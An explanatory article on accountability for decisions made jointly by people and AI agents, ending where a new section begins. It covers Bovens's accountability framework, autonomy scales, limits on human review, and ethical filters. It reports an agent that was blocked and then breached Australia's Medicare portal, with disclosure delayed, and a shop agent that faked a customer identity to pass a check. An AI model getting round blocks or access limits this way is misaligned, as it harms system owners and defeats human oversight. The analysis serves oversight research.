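# Accountability for decisions made jointly by humans and autonomous AI agents

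## What a joint decision is, and what it means to answer for one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, often many in a row, through software tools or machines. When an agent works with people, it typically proposes or acts, and a person sets its limits beforehand or approves or overrides its proposals. A joint decision is one whose outcome depends on what at least one person and at least one AI agent did. Accountability concerns who must explain that outcome afterwards, to whom, and with what consequences. Scholars of public administration, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have worked on this problem, often under different names.

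### The housing office

In an invented example, a city's housing office makes emergency rent payments to households about to lose their homes. An AI agent reads each application, looks up records of income and tenancy, and proposes to grant or refuse the payment. A separate program checks the proposal against the office's written rules, one of which forbids refusing a household with children unless the file contains proof of current income. Proposals that pass take effect immediately, while those that break a rule go to an officer, who may approve them anyway or make a new decision.

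A mother of two applies after losing her job. The agent finds no recent payslip, takes her income from the previous year's tax record and proposes a refusal. The program blocks it. The officer has forty blocked cases to clear that day, sees an income figure above the limit and releases the refusal. Five weeks later the landlord evicts the family, which was entitled to the money.

The refusal is a joint decision because the family would have stayed housed if either the agent or the officer had acted differently. The program in the middle is an ethical filter, which is a check, separate from whoever proposes an action, that allows, blocks, changes or refers the action according to stated ethical rules. The company that developed the agent and put it on the market is the provider, and the housing office, which uses it, is the deployer. The agent's autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out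 actions without a person deciding each one. It is high for proposals that pass the filter and lower for those the filter blocks.

Suppose also that an auditing firm had tested the filter on two thousand old applications before the launch, and had stated in writing that the filter stops every refusal of a household with children that lacks proof of income. That document is a certificate, which is a statement by a named party that a system meets a stated requirement, with evidence, scope and conditions. The certificate was accurate, and the filter did stop this refusal. The family still lost its home because nobody had tested how officers handle forty blocked cases a day.

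The family's case shows the differences between accountability, responsibility and liability, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Accountability is an actor's duty to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The director of the housing office owes the city council an explanation despite never having seen the file. Responsibility is the moral relation to an outcome that makes it fitting to blame someone for it, credit them with it or demand that they answer for it. The officer bears some responsibility, though perhaps less than the manager who set the workload. Liability is a legal duty to pay or suffer punishment for harm. Depending on local law, the city might owe the family damages even if everyone in the building behaved reasonably, or owe nothing even if several people behaved badly.

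### Bovens's account of accountability

The working definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, set out to establish whether European Union officials were accountable. He found that people used the word for almost any good conduct, so he defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he calls the broad sense a virtue and the narrow sense a mechanism. The mechanism is more useful for the housing office because an outsider can check whether each of its parts is there.

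The actor is already hard to identify, since it could be the officer, the manager, the director, the office as a body, the provider or the auditing firm. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where outsiders struggle to find out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. The AI agent is a poor candidate because an actor in Bovens's sense must be obliged to explain its conduct. The agent can produce an explanation on request, but it has no such obligation and loses nothing by giving a bad one.

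Forums are easier to find. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, which for the family might be the city council, a court, an ombudsman, a disciplinary body for housing officers (if the city has one) and a tenants' association. A court would want to know whether the refusal was lawful, while an auditor might care more about what the whole scheme costs. Bovens doubts that social forums always qualify, since many of them, like a tenants' association that can only publish a complaint, can neither judge nor sanction.

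The case gets difficult when someone asks for an explanation. The officer can say truthfully that she saw an income above the limit. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe an official in nearly the same position, who ranks job applicants with rating software because her managers press her to use it and she has little time. Nobody has taught her that the software is unfit for the post she is filling. She explains her reasons honestly, but they argue that no reasonable questioner should accept her explanation, because she does not understand the software well enough to justify what it led her to do. Blaming or punishing her does not supply the missing justification. They add that citizens may have a right to answers from the official but not from her managers or the software's developer. The family's lawyer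 would face the same problem when asking why the agent used an old tax record.

Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. He counts informal consequences too, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The officer can lose her job, the office can lose a lawsuit and the provider can lose the contract. The provider can also retrain the agent or switch it off, which may well protect the next family but looks more like a repair than a penalty.

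Under Bovens's definition, the filter does not provide accountability. He treats accountability as one form of control among several, and notes that orders, rules and incentives steer conduct without making anyone explain it. The filter is a control of that kind because it acts before the decision, whereas accountability in his sense comes afterwards. Publishing the filter's rules on the city's website would not create accountability either, since a forum would still be needed to use that information.

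### How an agent differs from a faulty tool and from a colleague

If a calculator in the housing office had added two numbers wrongly, an investigator could find the fault by comparing what it did with what its maker had specified. That comparison isn't possible for the agent, because its goal was to assess applications and it chose a means, last year's tax record, that nobody had specified or forbidden. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that the usual method of finding fault, which identifies an actor, establishes a duty and connects a breach of it to an injury, assumes human agents, decisions taken in sequence and causes that an investigator can trace, and that AI agents break all three assumptions at once. In the worst case, a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers call this a responsibility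 gap.

Loi and Spielkamp trace the problem to delegation in general rather than to AI, and say that many arrangements without any computing raise the same difficulties. Medsker and Virmani themselves make a related argument about the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it for a rational being that gives itself moral law. Medsker and Virmani say that no current system is autonomous in Kant's sense, and that explaining a failure by the system's "autonomy" draws attention away from the people who set its permissions, trained it and approved its use.

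That seems to be the right place to look for someone to answer, since somebody at the housing office did give the agent access to tax records. But answering for the permission isn't enough to answer for the refusal, because the official who granted access may have had good reasons for it and no reason to expect this use. The rating software that Loi and Spielkamp discuss does one fixed job, so its user can learn in advance what it is for. When an agent picks its own steps, what goes wrong is further removed from what people chose, and increasingly so as the agent becomes more autonomous. More of the explaining then falls on whoever set the limits, and less on whoever was at the desk.

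Replace the agent with a junior clerk and the case becomes an ordinary one of teamwork, for which Bovens lists four approaches:

- A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor and leave its members alone.
- It can call the person at the top, who answers to the outside for everyone below and then calls subordinates to account internally.
- It can pick any member and hold that person to account for the whole, which Bovens thinks appropriate only in special circumstances, such as small collegiate bodies.
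- It can judge each person by his or her actual contribution, as medical tribunals judge doctors. Bovens considers this much the fairest.

The fairest approach, judging each member's part separately, works less well when the team includes an agent. A tribunal can weigh the officer's haste and the manager's quota, but it cannot hold the agent to account for choosing the tax record, because the agent holds no post, owns nothing and cannot be a defendant. Treating the housing office as one actor avoids this problem, since the family then has to show only what the office did. However, it leaves out the provider, a separate organisation that probably knows more than anyone else about why the agent behaved as it did.

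### From learning machines to general-purpose agents

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias asked who is responsible for what a machine does when it keeps learning after it leaves the factory and its makers can no longer predict its behavior. Robert Sparrow asked the same question in 2007 about autonomous weapons, where the harm is a death and blame could fall on the programmer, the commander or the machine.

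In the 2010s computer scientists turned to human-agent collectives, groups in which people and software agents have to agree on what to do. Disaster response was a favourite setting, with people and drones searching together for casualties. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) models two such teams containing 11 agents. It treats certification as convincing a legal authority that the designers have dealt with the relevant safety requirements. Its survey of earlier research found that engineers had applied formal checking to the safety of autonomous systems but had done little on their ethics. The paper's method works on systems with a finite number of states, so the engineers must specify in advance what each drone can do.

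Nobody can write such a list for the general-purpose agents of the mid-2020s, which are built on large language models and can browse the web, run code and operate other software. Medsker and Virmani report that these agents have deleted databases, advised patients and generated legal documents in live use.

### The Medicare portal breach of June 2026

In June 2026, a research team at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other routes, and gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. He said it opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

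OpenAI gave a more exact account in its notice to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics.

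The question of who knew what, and when, caused more anger than the damage did. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Albanese's account and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The latter drew on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaches the Medicare portal |
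| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a retrospective review of "billions" of runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and report it to the national cyber security centre |
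| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese makes it public |

Eighty-three days passed between the breach and the email, and OpenAI had a record of the incident for at least the last 29 of them. The government then took nine days to pass the news on to the prime minister's office.

This was a joint decision in the same sense as the housing office's refusal. People chose the task and the model, and the agent chose the portal and how to get in. By OpenAI's own account, reported in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the model was for internal use only and ran without the safeguards that the company applies to its public products. People at OpenAI made that choice. Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", the kind of phrase that Medsker and Virmani warn about, but he took his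 complaint to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI answered as a single actor, the first of Bovens's four approaches. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it conceded that its models had accessed Australian government "websites" (plural) without authorisation. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney. According to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI should have alerted the government sooner and promised to report future incidents immediately. Altman did not appear, and Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, treated his absence as a way of escaping some of the publicity. On Bovens's view, publicity is itself a consequence.

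The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also faulted the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks and which did not fit this kind of incident. Formal consequences are less certain. Albanese said in September that the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of such incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). However, the review itself creates no duty to report, and the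 government does not plan to introduce its AI safety legislation until 2027.

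## How an agent's autonomy is measured and what it does to human review

When an agent chooses more of its own steps, a person can check fewer of them beforehand. A forum that asks who decided what therefore needs a measure of the agent's autonomy. Engineers graded machines by autonomy long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Researchers have measured the autonomy of AI agents by the role left to the person, the code that runs the agent, and how people use agents.

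### The role left to the person

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on the agent's ability, they imagine asking the same agent at every level, with the same model, tools and computer, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

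- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** User and agent divide up a shared plan. The user can edit the agent's work and take over any part of it.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over.
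- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it can't get past, such as a login page, or an action that needs the user's consent.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the activity log and switch the agent off.

The housing office's agent runs at roughly level 4, because the officer hears only about blocked proposals. The office could move it to any other level without changing the model.

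That freedom makes it hard to give a product a single level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 products, using public documents and correspondence with developers, and placed ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, a person works at levels 1 and 2 during the building, choosing triggers and permissions. The finished agents often run at levels 3 to 5, and a new email or database change can start them without human involvement. The level therefore depends heavily on the deployer, and a provider's description of the product may not reveal it.

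Feng and colleagues also propose a test in which an evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds human involvement until the agent's success rate passes a chosen threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This seems to fit poorly with their own definition, because the least help an agent needs depends largely on its ability. An agent that could decide every housing case unaided would be rated level 5, even in an office that requires an officer's signature on each one.

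### The code that runs the agent

A language model becomes an agent through orchestration code, the software that passes the model's output to tools and returns the results. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score that code without running it, rating five attributes as low, middle or high. Two concern impact: which actions the system can take, and how well its environment contains it. The other three concern oversight: whether exchanges between agents follow a fixed course, how often the system consults a person, and what it lets people observe. Some of this information can be found in a single line of code. For example, in AutoGen, the open-source framework they studied, a developer can set human input to "always", "terminate" or "never".

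Three researchers scored the autonomy of ten applications that use AutoGen. They rated seven as never consulting the user and eight as able to run any code. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add tools that don't appear in the framework's settings. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that whoever writes the defaults decides a good deal about oversight.

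Reading an agent's code takes few resources and does not require running a possibly dangerous agent. But an application can consult a person at the top level while many subordinate agents run without any human input. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. Code also cannot show what happens once a request for approval reaches someone, such as a housing officer with forty cases to clear that day.

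### What people do with agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, draws on two sets of usage records. The first consists of complete sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records and staff did not read them.

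Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The rise was smooth, and Anthropic argues that it should have jumped with each new model if autonomy depended on ability alone.

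People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. That may be right, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

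The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user and the product's design.

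Later in the year, Anthropic made many Claude Code sessions more autonomous by changing the product rather than the model. Claude Code had asked users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans would start with an automated check instead of manual approval. A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks bypassed. The change also made the February measure harder to interpret, because a session without manual approval no longer implies that the user chose to trust the agent.

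Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures autonomy in decisions instead of minutes. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and the agent took around ten actions per instruction. The housing agent's use of last year's tax record was a decision about how to do the task, the kind that users in this study mostly left to the agent.

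OpenAI's figures show how far delegation can go. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that on 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had the company's Codex agent running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which requires several agents running at once. At some point that week, 28.6% of the company's users had five or more agents running together, while about two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI is not a typical employer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work.

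Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. The rate was 79% for checking training runs, but the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Even within one company, an agent may need close supervision on some jobs and little on others.

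Usage data also have limits. Anthropic cannot link its customers' tool calls into whole sessions or see whether anyone reviews the results afterwards. It found that Claude tended to overcount human involvement, so its estimate that 73% of calls had a person in the loop is an upper limit. Usage data are also available only after launch, so they cannot help a deployer decide whether to launch.

### How many actions people can review

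*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, reduces the problem of review to one inequality:

V × L ≤ C

Human review becomes nominal if V × L stays above C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the time reviewers have available in that period.

Suppose an agent takes 1,200 actions a day and each needs two minutes of review. Reviewing them all takes 40 hours, so the deployer needs five full-time reviewers, each working eight hours with no breaks or other duties. Ten such agents need fifty reviewers. A single reviewer assigned to one agent can either check 240 actions properly and leave the other 960 unreviewed, or spend 24 seconds on every action.

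Rushed review can also make errors look rarer to the deployer. If a share p of outputs is wrong and reviewers catch a share d of those, they catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). If 1% of the 1,200 daily actions are wrong, reviewers who catch three-quarters of the twelve errors find nine and miss three. If haste cuts their catch rate to a quarter, they find three and miss nine. The deployer sees only the errors that reviewers catch, so its error count falls even though three times as many errors get through.

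*Queue & AI* (2026) models how a reviewer divides her time among drafts. A minute spent on one draft delays every task behind it, so as the queue grows, she rationally saves her time for drafts that look more suspicious. In the model, she checks more when a missed error would do more harm or when checking is more effective. Even if she did nothing else all day, the housing officer had only twelve minutes for each of her forty blocked cases, and an income figure above the limit did not look suspicious.

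Hiring more reviewers helps, but *Flow-by-Flow* assumes that review capacity grows more slowly than AI output can. The other remedy is to send reviewers fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and finds that safety is highest when less than 100% of actions are referred, because tired reviewers get worse at reviewing every action. But choosing which actions to refer is hard. When reviewers in that study labelled 125 agent actions for risk, they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52).

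*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load per reviewer for each tier of risk. When the load exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers. Automated rules can handle actions that are low-risk and reversible, while people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high in impact. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, about ten of the 1,200 daily actions would need human review, which would take twenty minutes. But nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake, and a housing office would have a different mix. The saving also depends on correctly identifying which actions need review.

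### What the reviewer still sees

An agent's level of autonomy determines what humans can review and when. The table applies Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels to the housing office.

| Officer's role | What she sees | When she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Every record the agent fetches, because she asked for it | Before each step |
| Collaborator | The plan for the case and the work in progress | Before and during |
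| Consultant | The plan, and any question the agent raises | At the plan, then when the agent asks |
| Approver | Proposals that need her consent | Before those take effect, after the rest |
| Observer | The log | Afterwards, apart from the off switch |

As an operator, the officer would have known that the income figure came from last year's tax record, because she would have requested the record herself. As a consultant, she would have known only if the plan mentioned it. As an approver, she saw only a proposed refusal and the figure. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, although most of those requests were probably for harmless commands.

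Even an officer who read every file could miss some harms. The agent might, for example, ask for one more document whenever an applicant's address doesn't exactly match the register. Each request would be reasonable, but over a thousand files the requests would fall mostly on families who have moved often, and many of them would give up. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma here. Reviewing each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, but the pattern can be reviewed only after the harm has occurred. The paper divides an agent's work into specification, action and inspection, and moves much of the human effort to the first and last. At the housing office, that would mean setting a rule about mismatched addresses before the launch and regularly counting abandoned applications by type of household. The count would not help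 the first families affected, but it could lead to a better rule for later ones.

### Autonomy, stakes and reversibility

Autonomy concerns who chooses an action, stakes concern how much harm a wrong action does, and reversibility concerns whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly and easily. Measures of autonomy sometimes mix these together. Cihon and colleagues count the ability to run any code as part of an agent's autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues treat the range of available tools separately, as "agency". Their example is an agent that runs all day unsupervised, and so is highly autonomous, but can do very little because its only tool is a calculator.

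*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates what an agent may work on from how independently it may act. Its scale of independence runs from observing to recommending, acting with approval, acting alone within limits, and delegating authority to other agents. An agent might therefore be allowed to work on million-dollar payments but only to recommend them.

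Anthropic's data show that, in practice, more autonomous actions can carry less risk. Claude scored groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Automatic meeting reminders got 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while fetching patients' medical records on request got 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are a model's rough judgments, useful mainly for comparison, but the ordering is plausible.

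Suppose that after the eviction the housing director makes the agent less autonomous, so that it only drafts decisions and the officer must confirm each one. Feng and colleagues recommend low autonomy for high-stakes work, partly because accountability is clearer when the user stays in charge. But the stakes are the same, since a family can still lose its home because of a wrong refusal. If the office receives 200 applications a day, the officer now has under two and a half minutes for each, where she used to have twelve for each blocked case. The agent still needs the filter, the rule about proof of current income and somebody who watches the refusals as a whole. Feng and colleagues similarly argue, about corporate safety tests, that an agent that needs only a simple approval to produce a dangerous result is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

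How late a check can come depends on how long the decision can be reversed. The agent's refusal could be reversed for five weeks, until the landlord evicted the family. A second officer who reread refusals within a week could have corrected it after the agent had acted. After the eviction, the office could pay the family compensation but probably could not give them back their home. A mistaken grant costs the office money, some of which it may recover. The director could therefore let the agent make grants on its own, with a sample checked each month, and have an officer work through every refusal before it goes out.

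## How an ethical filter checks a proposed action

When an agent acts with little supervision, an ethical filter is often the only check on a proposed action before the agent carries it out. How much protection the filter provides depends on which facts it uses, who wrote its rules and what it does when a proposed action breaks one.

### One refusal, step by step

In the housing office, the agent sends the filter a short structured message proposing to refuse an application because the household's income is above the limit. The filter then looks up the facts that its rules mention. For the rule about households with children, it checks whether there are any children and what income documents are on file. The household has two children, and the file holds last year's tax record. That record isn't proof of current income, so the refusal would break the rule.

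The filter can respond to a proposal in four ways:

- **Allow.** The refusal takes effect, as it would have if the file had held a recent payslip showing too high an income.
- **Block.** The refusal does not take effect, and the agent has to propose something else.
- **Change.** The filter substitutes a permitted action, such as asking the mother for proof that she has lost her job.
- **Refer.** The refusal goes to a person, who decides.

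The office had set its filter to block and refer, so the case went to an officer who had forty others to clear. If the filter had instead changed the refusal to a request for documents, the family might have stayed in its home under the same rule.

Gathering facts is the step most likely to go wrong. If the filter accepts the agent's statement that income is "verified", the rule gives no protection. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated shop where an agent had to identify a customer before touching an order. The customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's database accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The researchers propose an exact check that rejects any identifier that does not appear earlier in the session. The housing office's equivalent would be a filter that opens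 the file and reads the date on the income document itself.

### Vetoes and predicted consequences

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the first working filter of this kind to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Arkin designed his "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. It intercepts any command that would use lethal force, turns the available evidence into logical statements, and tests them against prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor vetoes any command that breaks a prohibition or fails to meet an obligation. If the command passes, the governor searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to hit the target with the least collateral damage. Arkin's team acknowledged a major assumption, that the machine could tell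 targets apart accurately in war. Their test scenarios supplied that information in advance.

The consequence engine, built by Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, judges actions by their predicted outcomes rather than against a list of forbidden acts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot that detects a person walking towards a hole. The engine simulates every action open to the robot and scores the predicted outcome for both the person and the robot, with 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot carries on with its task. Otherwise, the engine picks the action that is least bad for the person, which can mean deliberately bumping into them.

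Winfield's group tested an ethical filter using small robots as stand-ins for people. When one "human" was in danger, the rescuer robot saved it every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%. The outcome depended on noise, which "human" moved first and whether the rescuer had time to reach both.

To check the rent refusal, an Arkin-style governor would need only the rule and the file. A consequence engine would have to predict that the landlord would evict the family, which is much harder than predicting where a robot will move. But the engine could catch a harmful refusal that no rule covers. Because it must simulate each option, it is also limited to agents with few options, and a general-purpose agent that can write and run code has far too many.

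### Rule languages and language models as judges

Most filters for language-model agents have returned to explicit rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language in which each rule names a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. One example rule is triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user to confirm if not. A refusal would trigger the housing rule, which would then check for children and missing proof of income. The available responses are to stop, ask the user, carry out a substitute action, or have the model re-examine its plan.

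Some rules concern the sequence of actions. For example, a shop may let an agent open an order only after identifying the customer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a filter for such rules. It records every tool call and checks whether the next proposed call would break a rule. Before the agent can open an order, the record must show a successful customer lookup, and the customer found must own the order. If a call fails the check, the model has to generate another until one complies or it runs out of attempts.

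Writing rules by hand is slow, so *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract them from policy documents, and experts can correct the result. Because some extracted rules are inaccurate, ShieldAgent gives each rule a weight instead of treating it as absolute. It then compares how well the rules fit a world where the agent takes the action with one where it doesn't, and allows the action if the difference clears a threshold. In the paper's tests, it caught 90.1% of violated rules with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

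A language model can also perform the whole check as a judge. It takes the policy and the proposed action as input and outputs whether the policy permits the action. Nobody has to translate the policy into a formal language, but the result depends on how well the model interprets what it is given. Kamath and colleagues tested one such judge, DynaGuard, on a shop agent whose policy required it to identify customers first. When a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number, the agent opened the order and disclosed its details without checking who she was.

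Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on everyday descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. The model gives a robot arm's task a risk score, and the arm retreats to a safe position if the score is too high. On examples held back from training, the model passed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable acts and rejected 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. A filter that relied only on these classifications would let through 33% of unacceptable actions (its miss rate) and stop 22% of acceptable ones (its false-block rate). These error rates are too high for most offices to use the filter without a person checking its decisions.

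### The mechanical conscience formula

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, express the "change" response as a formula. Their filter looks for an action close to the agent's proposal, but adds a penalty for every norm that the action would break:

u\* = the u that minimises ‖u − u₀‖² + η Ψ(x, u)

Ψ(x, u) = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ(x, u, ξ))

- **u₀** is the action that the agent proposed, **u** is any action the filter could put in its place, and **u\*** is the one it chooses.
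- **‖u − u₀‖²** is the squared distance between the two, so large changes cost much more than small ones.
- **x** is the situation as the system estimates it, and **ξ** is the context, such as the regulations that apply.
- **φᵢ** measures how well the action satisfies norm number i. Zero or more means that it complies, and a negative value gives the severity of the breach.
- **αᵢ** is the weight of that norm.
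- **Ψ** adds up the weighted breaches. It is zero if the action breaks no norm.
- **η** sets how strongly breaches count against staying close to the proposal.

Suppose the housing agent proposes paying $900 to a family that owes $1,200 in rent, and a norm with a weight of 2 requires payments to cover the whole debt. The office can pay either amount. In units of hundreds of dollars, a $900 payment is at squared distance 0 from the proposal and falls short of the norm by 3. A $1,200 payment is at squared distance 9 and meets the norm.

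| Option | Distance cost | Ψ | Total if η = 1 | Total if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $900 | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Pay $1,200 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With η = 1 the filter allows the short payment, and with η = 2 it corrects it. If the office could pay any amount, the filter would choose $1,100 with η = 2, leaving the family $100 short. It would choose full payment only at η = 3. Batzorig and colleagues describe the correction as the smallest that makes the action acceptable. But the formula weighs norms against closeness to the proposed action and will accept a breach if its penalty is small enough, so it suits norms that can be partly met better than it suits prohibitions.

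The formula also requires a numerical distance between actions. That distance is defined for dollar amounts and positions in space, but not for a refusal and a request for a payslip. Somebody would have to invent a number for those, and their choice could determine the outcome of the case.

### Exact checks and judgments

A machine can check compliance with some norms exactly. For a spending cap, it adds the proposed payment to the total so far and compares the sum with the limit. If an applicant has withdrawn consent to the use of her tax records, the filter can block every later lookup. Agent-C checks a refund rule the same way, by verifying that the money goes back to the original payment method or to a gift card. These checks give the same answer every time, and an outsider can repeat them. They still depend on good records, because the filter can't block a lookup if the withdrawal of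 consent is sitting unread in someone's inbox.

Whether an action is fair, cruel or unduly pressuring depends on context. Three reminders about a missing document may help one applicant and feel like harassment to another who has just left hospital. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, argue that most important norms are too vague and context-dependent to be much use unless whoever applies them can reason about the case. They call a machine implicitly ethical if it complies because it cannot do otherwise, and put a vehicle fitted with Arkin's governor in that group. An explicitly ethical machine weighs the considerations itself, so a car might break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident, but it may also weigh them wrongly.

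If an ethical filter lets through a payment above the cap, an investigator can look for the defect. But a filter with no defect may still let through a letter that a tenant finds threatening. The investigator then has to ask whether the filter's judgment was reasonable, as they would with a caseworker's.

An office can replace a rule that requires judgment, such as "do not pressure applicants", with an exact one, such as a limit of two reminders a week. The office can test the exact rule, but one cruel letter would comply with it. It is probably most sensible to let exact checks block actions automatically, and to refer a case to a person when a model judges that an action breaks a rule, as long as people have time to review the referrals.

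### Who writes the rules, and what happens when they conflict

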